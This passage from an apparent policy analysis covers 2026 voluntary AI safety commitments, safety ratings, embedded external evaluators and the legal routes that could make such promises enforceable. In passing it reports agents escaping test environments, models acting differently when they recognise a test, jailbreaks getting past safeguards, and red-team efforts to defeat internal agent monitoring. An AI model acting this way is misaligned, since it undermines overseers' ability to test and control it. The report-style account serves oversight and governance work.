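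The commitment to shutdown mechanisms is firmer. Developers promise to be able to restrict, pause or shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This is probably the most useful clause, after a summer in which agents escaped from test environments. It requires a company to build the mechanism but lets the company decide whether to use it. Governments promised to give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting dangers without fear of retaliation. The AI employees' letter of 2024 had asked companies to support such channels.

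#### Who signed

The official lists of the Paris Declaration's signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments and nine companies. The Canadian prime minister's office names six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Both lists include Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list.

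The Canadian list is more likely to be right. The Dutch list consists of France and the eight governments whose leaders, according to ABC Color, attended the meeting, so the Dutch government may have counted everyone present. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Finland's president confirmed his country's support for the declaration. The British government confirmed only that its prime minister had taken part and wanted to raise AI during its G20 presidency in 2027, while Japan's prime minister stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. The confusion matters because a list is one of the main things officials contribute, and nobody can hold Britain to a promise if it is unclear whether Britain made one.

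The companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord. The Accord, which Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, asks for auditors but not publication, while the Call asks for disclosure but sets no deadline. The Call remains open, so others could still sign.

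#### Does it lack teeth?

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French non-profit that works on AI safety, objected that the Call is too weak. The Call sets no shared limits on risk, and the Élysée's announcement gave neither a timetable nor sanctions. Before the meeting, CeSIA had predicted in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* that companies would abandon, bypass or ignore voluntary principles. It wants governments to agree on red lines that no AI developer may cross, and it wants an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance.

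The criticism of the Call is fair. A signatory could train a model that its rivals consider far too dangerous without breaking any clause, provided it disclosed the known risks and could switch the model off. The comparison with the IAEA is less straightforward, because most of the agency's safety standards are recommendations and its teams usually review a plant's safety at the host country's invitation. Its compulsory inspections rest on treaties and are meant to stop countries diverting nuclear material to weapons. The nuclear example supports CeSIA's case for binding rules on the gravest dangers, but it also shows that governments rely on voluntary standards for everyday safety.

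### What survived the change of US administration

The change of American president in January 2025 tested which of these arrangements could outlast the officials who made them. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their training and the results of their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, which ended the legal duty. The voluntary commitments of 2023 remained, but without sponsors in government. The official fact sheet is now in an archive of the Biden White House's website, and outside researchers went on to measure whether companies had kept their commitments.

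Liu describes how the administration turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI and shifted its focus from safety to security. Testing continued, as the ChatGPT Agent flaws show, because it was useful to OpenAI and to a government worried about cyberattacks. Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name in February 2025. That month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the international AI summit in Paris.

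Safety frameworks kept spreading during the same period. Companies had committed to them voluntarily at the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted, so no American official could revoke the commitment. Compulsory reporting had stronger legal force but depended on one president's signature. The 2026 order and accord also depend on a president's support.

Liu thinks officials can make such arrangements last if they build them into government routines. Her example is the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2014. In 2016 officials reorganised the yearly security audits of federal agencies around the guide's five categories. Agencies already had a responsible officer and an auditor, so they needed no new posts or money. In 2017 a presidential order gave each agency 90 days to report how it was applying the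 guide, and an agency that did badly risked losing part of its technology budget. Government contracts then spread the guide to the private sector, although most private infrastructure operators can still ignore it.

The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the Obama administration proposed in 2012, was also a voluntary code, but it had a different outcome. It set out seven rights over personal data, and the president promised to work with Congress to put it into law. When officials drafted a bill in 2015, companies said it would burden innovation, and consumer groups said it was full of loopholes. No member of Congress sponsored it. Liu's explanation is that the government controlled its own agencies' budgets but had no comparable hold over Facebook or Google.

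She expects AI to resemble cybersecurity more than privacy, because the government buys AI and developers value the prestige of its contracts. A federal buyer could, for example, require a developer to have passed a review under Executive Order 14409. But purchasing power helps safety only when the buyer wants it. The Department of War used its position as a buyer to press developers to relax their limits on military use.

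### What a government gives up

A government that relies on pledges cannot compel companies to cooperate. It can review only the models that developers submit, and the accord does not require companies to share their auditors' findings with it. If officials learn of a serious weakness, they can ask the company to delay a release or threaten to use another law. The accord also covers only six companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord's controls do not appear to apply to the rest of the industry, and that some commentators doubt whether they are strict or clear enough.

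After a public signing, a legislator who proposes a bill also has to explain why the pledge is insufficient, before anyone knows how it has worked. Liu warns of "a decade of voluntary commitments" with no enforceable accountability. But a pledge can also give advocates of legislation a text to build on. Several policy groups responded to the June order by calling on Congress to make it mandatory.

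Public confidence is harder to assess. Liu cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center report in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and wonders whether voluntary arrangements can reassure people when the government acts as a partner and adviser. The survey cannot resolve this question because it did not compare voluntary rules with compulsory ones and predates the 2026 order and accord.

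Partnership also makes it harder for officials to speak independently. The White House said that at the December meeting on the accord, its task force and the companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The assessment may well be correct, but the companies that made the discoveries helped give this reassurance, and officials had just agreed deadlines that they depended on the same companies to meet.

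## How outsiders check whether a practice is followed

A voluntary promise can gain standing only if people outside the company can detect a breach. A developer that quietly skips a round of promised tests faces no consequences, because nobody knows to ask why. A company that runs every test is also worse off, since outsiders cannot tell it apart from one that skipped some, and it does the extra work without earning more trust.

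Government testers do some of this checking, but researchers, non-profits and specialist firms do most of it. They can read what a developer publishes, test a finished model, review the company's internal evidence, or work inside the company. Each of these methods requires more cooperation from the developer than the one before.

### Reading published documents

A small team can compare many companies by reading what they publish, which requires no one's permission. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* does this for the eight commitments of 2023. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on the original wording, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it for their jobs. Two researchers separately scored all 16 signatories on every question, using only what the companies had published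 by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so the researchers suspect that the first group scored higher because its ordinary business already fitted the commitments better.

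Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, and the commitment ranks last on either figure. The difference equals the effect of giving Palantir full marks, as in the table, instead of zero, as in the text.

Scores like these have limits, which the researchers mostly acknowledge. A zero means that they found no adequate public document, but the company may still have done the work. This matters most for security, where a detailed account could help a thief. A high score may not reflect any work either. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models got full marks. The researchers also credited any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with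 child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Because the researchers scored only signatories, and only at one point in time, they could not tell whether the promises had changed anyone's behaviour.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement. The institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a survey it sent them. Seven reviewers then graded each company in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The reviewers drew on 37 indicators but chose how much weight to give each one, and the institute averaged their grades.

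The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind received a C, as did OpenAI, down from a C+ in the previous edition. Meta got a D+, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety", which concerns plans for keeping control of far more capable systems.

The reviewers also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Each company had published its own revisions, but few readers follow successive versions of four policies. The index grouped the changes together as a retreat, which brought them news coverage.

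It also showed that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still lacked the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul. Anyone could see that breach because the companies had promised to publish the frameworks.

The grades are harder to verify than the compliance scores. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot work out how a company got its C. The institute also campaigns on the issue it grades, and one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that lobbies for AI regulation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

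The companies do not seem to have replied publicly to the July grades. Their main chance to respond is the survey, which comes before the grades. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published Anthropic's survey answers for the previous edition. In one answer, Anthropic referred the institute to the company's transparency pages and said it expected to share more soon.

Another rating, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, shows more clearly how companies react. It scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about a model's data, computing power, capabilities and use. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers, many of them at Stanford, invited companies to submit reports, some of which contained information that had not been public. It fell back to about 40 in December 2025, but the researchers had rewritten many indicators by then, so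 the last two figures are not strictly comparable. A company can evidently be open about its models without having adopted the safety practice in question. IBM scored 95, the best result so far, while its answer to the Seoul promise was still only a summary of its existing governance.

Outsiders who closely read a single document eventually reach evidence that the company has not published. *Review of the CB risk determination* examines Anthropic's conclusions about chemical and biological risks from its model Mythos 5.1. The reviewers objected that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and had not disclosed any outside assessment of the non-public evidence. They wanted a third party to see all the data and ask follow-up questions.

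### Testing a finished model

Testers can discover problems that no company document mentions. In 2024, the American and British government institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The model gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Tests like this can show that a company's safeguards are less effective than it promised, even if it made the promise in good faith.

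Developers long granted this access irregularly. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found no sign that METR had received special access in the following months. According to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the GPT-4 evaluators still needed to test the final version and further train the model themselves before they could judge it reliably. Such tests have since become more regular, and METR published summaries of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and on Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

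Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, thinks tests of a finished model come too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model may do serious damage while only the company's staff are using it, and that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester never sees. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion, but the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal evaluation, supports it.

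Testing a finished model also leaves most of a company's promises unchecked, because it cannot show whether the company protected the model's weights, ran its own tests on schedule or overruled its safety staff.

### Reviewing internal evidence

An outsider who reads a company's private evidence can judge whether it supports the company's public claims. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) used non-public material from Anthropic in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that the report did not adequately support the claim. METR kept this conclusion when it revised its review. It criticised Anthropic's argument but did not find that the risk was high.

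Such reviews are now fairly frequent at Anthropic. METR published five between October 2025 and November 2026. It has also tested the software companies use to detect misbehaviour by their internal AI agents. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered vulnerabilities the companies had not known about.

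The company still chooses which documents to hand over. A reviewer can find weak arguments in them but may never learn of an embarrassing test result that the company left out.

### Working inside the company

An embedded evaluator works at the company and can look for evidence that nobody has selected in advance. Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to having them. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, and examine both its models and how it trains them.

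#### METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic reasons that it cannot release all its safety evidence, because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, but that it can let evaluators see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

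Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share those details, after internal approval, when an assessment really depends on them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team works under binding agreements and that METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work.

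Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can remove passages in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a cut without revealing what was in it. If METR could not object, readers would be unable to tell a report with harmless omissions from one that had lost its main finding.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has much narrower access than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest, including SecureBio, investigate limited questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic will consider giving it wider access afterwards.

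Under its own rules, SecureBio publishes an independent report or statement alongside the company's when disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. In the lowest tier, it can follow that rule only if Anthropic agrees. It had already published a pilot review of the previous Risk Report, so the restriction has not stopped it from publishing so far.

#### OpenAI's pilot

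Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would detect it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second, broader study of monitoring depends on further agreement.
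- Transluce, a research non-profit, is spending six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which builds tools for studying the inner workings of models, is monitoring and debugging training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI is giving assessors some valuable material, including unreleased models, training data and records from its monitoring systems. But the programme does not match Altman's promise. Assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said employees help evaluators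 find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out a more basic gap, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check was the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, which requires an outside auditor, but thezvi notes that it did not mention Altman's pledge.

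Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the programme a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. The three had worked closely on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, though as former employees they may have grievances. OpenAI reportedly dismissed them over how they shared information with an outside safety project, which could make the remaining staff more cautious with the new assessors.

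Apollo won one protection similar to METR's. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts limit its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

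### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR appears to meet that test. It is a non-profit that raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. AI companies have helped it in other ways, by giving it model access and compute credits.

Commercial evaluators have more complicated interests. The consulting firm Accenture formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large organisations, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also working with Anthropic. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but it has a reason to protect Claude's reputation. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's project looks like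 contract work. That need not make its research worse, but a team whose main audience is OpenAI's own staff is closer to a supplier than an auditor.

The companies also choose who evaluates them. OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the evaluation teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols do cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but a company can still decline to renew an evaluator it finds difficult, and evaluators know this when they write their reports. Earlier in October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they were worried about their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible over time, according to a person familiar with the talks.

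The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms that would reduce this dependence. Developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and evaluators would disclose any limits on their access. The terms would protect an evaluator once it had access, but would not stop a company from picking a lenient one.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

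METR's review of the February Risk Report is the best evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and the bank cannot send them away. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. METR can tell the public that Anthropic is wrong, but it depends on others to respond.

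Developers also have very few outside evaluators to choose from. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that have gone furthest in admitting outsiders, while also testing models and studying incidents elsewhere. It was stretched during its Hugging Face investigation, when three researchers had six days in total at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers. If METR withdrew from Anthropic in protest, few other organisations could do the same work.

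Hiring more evaluators would also spread sensitive information more widely. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they did not reach anything sensitive. Developers therefore have a legitimate security reason to limit access, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is acting for that reason or to avoid scrutiny.

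### Levels of assurance

Accountants handle a related problem by stating how much confidence a reader can place in their work. In a "limited assurance" report, they say they found nothing to suggest a serious error in the accounts. "Reasonable assurance" requires far more testing, and allows them to say that, in their opinion, the accounts are free of serious error.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and many colleagues, proposes a similar scale for AI, with four "AI Assurance Levels". An audit at the first level covers particular systems for a limited time and takes much of the company's information on trust. At the second, auditors have more time and access and examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally. The fourth level is continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors,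 which rival states might need before they relied on a treaty. Brundage and his colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The higher levels need methods that do not exist yet.

OpenAI's pilots fit the first level, since each covers a few systems or tests for a set period. METR's placement at Anthropic is probably closer to the second, because its team can examine the company's practices and is not limited to one model. Anthropic's tiers describe how much an evaluator may see and publish. They are separate from assurance levels, which describe how far a reader can rely on the result, so an evaluator in the top tier with only a week to work would still produce weak assurance.

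A common scale would also make it harder to pass off a brief inspection as a thorough one. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers, each with a favourable audit, would want to know whether the auditors had spent two weeks reading documents or six months inside the company. The White House accord does not specify a level of thoroughness.

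## How promises acquire legal weight without an AI statute

An outside evaluator can announce that a developer has broken a promise but cannot make the developer pay for the damage. Some older branches of American law provide ways to do that. An injured person can sue for negligence, a consumer agency can pursue misleading claims, and customers, insurers and investors can hold a company to what it told them.

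### Negligence and industry custom

Negligence is injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person usually has to prove four things: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant failed to take reasonable care, this caused the injury, and they suffered a real loss. To decide what was reasonable, judges and juries often look at what others in the same business do. If most developers run a certain test, that suggests the danger was well known and the test was practical and affordable.

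Custom is only evidence, however, and the leading American case rejected an entire industry's practice. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Forecasters had broadcast storm warnings by radio, and several other tugs had taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working receiver. According to Judge Learned Hand, only one company supplied its tugs with receivers, and the rest left the matter to their crews. His court still held the tugs' owner liable in 1932, because a reliable set cost little and would have warned the masters in time. He wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. The case arose under maritime law, but American lawyers cite it for negligence in general.

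In 1947 Hand put the underlying comparison into a formula. A party is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. If a $2 million test would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion loss, PL is $10 million, so skipping the test is careless. The formula is hard to apply to frontier models because nobody has a reliable figure for P.

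### A developer that skips a test

Suppose five developers test whether their new models will help a user break into hospital networks, and a sixth releases its model without the test. A criminal uses that model to shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient suffers lasting injury. The patient's lawyers could use the five rivals' system cards to show that the sixth developer should have known of the danger and could have tested for it. The developer might reply that it ran a different test that was just as good. If none of the six had run the test, the patient could still argue under *T.J. Hooper* that all of them should have.

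The sixth developer may also have promised the test in its own safety framework, but that promise gives the patient weaker evidence of reasonable care than the fact that rivals run the test. In 2002 the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial for Wal-Mart after a customer had slipped on a puddle and won damages. The trial judge had told jurors that they could treat the store's manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart itself regarded as ordinary care. The higher court reasoned that a company may set itself stricter rules than the law requires, and that the law should encourage this.

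### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law", the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The paper reasons that because courts consider what is reasonable and not merely what is common, a respected standard could count against a developer even if few companies follow it. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) makes the milder claim that regulators and courts often use voluntary standards as reference points. The organisation runs self-regulation programmes for industry, so it has an interest in voluntary standards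 carrying weight.

The *T.J. Hooper* decision lets a judge demand more than common practice, but doesn't specify where the judge should find the higher standard. The NIST guide recommends that organisations identify, measure and manage their risks. It sets no test or passing score for frontier models, so almost any developer could claim to have followed it.

Causation is a bigger obstacle. The injured patient would have to show that the missing test would have revealed the weakness, that the developer would have acted on the result, and that the criminal could not have used another company's model instead. The court in 1932 had an easier task because it could see what tugs with radios had done. Courts may also decide that the criminal rather than the developer caused the harm, unless the developer could have foreseen the crime. A safety framework could then be used against the company that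 published it, since a company that lists cyberattacks among its main threats cannot easily call one unforeseeable. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if their security was inadequate. They want AI companies to bear similar responsibility, but American courts do not have to accept the comparison.

Negligence law excludes many other victims. American courts usually reject claims from strangers who lost only money, and much of the damage from a cyberattack is purely financial. No American appeals court appears to have ruled on what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer, and companies can settle the cases most likely to produce such a ruling. The European Union considered a directive that would have let courts presume causation in some AI cases, but abandoned it in early 2025.

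### When a broken promise is deceptive

Laws against deceptive business practices avoid the problem of causation. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. Under the policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or harmed anyone.

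The FTC has already used a voluntary standard in this way. In 2016 it accused Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold software to dentists, of falsely advertising that its product protected patient records with industry-standard encryption. The FTC judged that claim against an encryption standard that NIST recommended. Section 5 did not require the company to use that standard, but the company had told customers that its protection was of that quality. It paid $250,000 to settle. The agency's AI cases so far, such as one against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", have mostly concerned claims about what a product can do.

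A safety promise could fall under the same law if it describes current conduct. A company that advertises that it tests every model before release makes a false claim if it then releases an untested one. Promises about the future are harder to challenge, because the FTC would probably have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise or went on advertising it after dropping it. A developer that announces a weaker policy before acting on it probably hasn't deceived anyone. The law therefore does little to stop developers from openly retreating from their pause pledges, a practice the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised.

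For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order about future conduct, and can seek large fines if the company breaks that order. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises. The order became final in 2012, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating the terms. If an AI developer settled a case about its safety claims, the order could similarly make a voluntary practice compulsory for that developer alone.

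States have their own consumer laws, and some allow fines from the start. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them. The suits mainly concern how the company promoted a consumer product, but they also cite its cybersecurity incidents as a sign of poor risk management. If a court accepts that link, the same laws may cover claims about a company's internal safety work.

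### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry opened in the summer. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that a senior official told Reuters the inquiry covered the whole industry and included METR. METR, which publishes its judgements of developers, may therefore have to hand over its own records.

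An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had later sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) cites the spokesperson as saying that individuals at other AI companies received similar demands. By 4 November the agency had taken no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI.

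Citing an unnamed source, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC could use the marketing material and safety records to compare what the companies claimed with what they did, but this is an inference, since the agency has not said which claims interest it, if any.

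The AI companies received civil investigative demands, which the FTC uses to find out whether particular conduct was unfair or deceptive, according to Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026). Such a demand shows that the FTC suspects a possible violation, but not that it has found one. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general market study, as it did in October with nine companies that may use personal data to set prices.

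FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that companies should answer for harm their products cause, and he objects to describing AI systems as if they were people. Infobae reports that he told Reuters that records of the incidents showed systems following instructions, not acting on their own. That view makes it harder for a developer to blame a rogue model, especially when the developer's own staff set the task during a test.

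Politics may affect how the FTC proceeds. Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for its executives' testimony appears to confirm this. The evidence is thin, because OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena and the FTC has not named the other people it wants to question. But enforcement depends on the agency's leaders, and The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* describes Ferguson's FTC as aligned with President Trump's priorities.

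### Contracts and insurance

A customer can make a safety practice binding by writing it into a contract. The US government does this with cybersecurity, requiring many defence contractors to follow a NIST security standard. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with security requirements in federal contracts. Its former head of cybersecurity had brought the case under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of the money recovered. A federal contract that required an AI developer to follow its safety framework could give the developer's employees the same incentive to report false claims of compliance.

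In the best-known dispute over safeguards between an AI developer and a buyer, the buyer wanted them removed. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after Dario Amodei refused to remove safeguards from its model, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that a private company was trying to control military decisions. Anthropic kept its safeguards but risked losing a customer.

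Insurers can enforce practices through the terms of their policies. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack on the company. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but it had protected only its firewall this way. It agreed to give up the policy, and so lost its cover over a false statement about a practice that no statute had required.

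Insurers have not yet done the same for frontier AI on any visible scale. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance to audits against its own standard, but its insurance is for businesses that use AI agents, not for catastrophes caused by the most capable models. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap on liability, like the one a 1957 law gives nuclear operators, could reward AI developers for adopting strict standards. A cap would make insurance easier to sell, although victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above it.

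### Statements to investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Investors who buy in such an offering can sue if the registration document contains a false or misleading statement about something important, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This gives the company a strong reason to disclose risks. Anthropic devoted 93 of the document's 335 pages to them, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

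The warnings also protect Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate. Investors who later complain that a safeguard failed will have trouble claiming they weren't warned. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing to mean that the company commits itself to embedded evaluators but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

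A warning does not protect a company if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook told investors that outsiders might improperly obtain its users' data, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica already had. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over that warning. An AI company whose models have entered other organisations' systems therefore takes a legal risk if it warns only that they could.

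### Does liability make promises vaguer?

If a precise promise can lead to a lawsuit, a careful lawyer will recommend a vague one. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a securities suit against the health insurer Cigna because its statements about integrity and compliance were too general for investors to rely on. But in 2012 a judge had allowed a securities suit to proceed against Massey Energy, a coal company, over the accident rate it publicised before an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. Investors argued that the figures were false.

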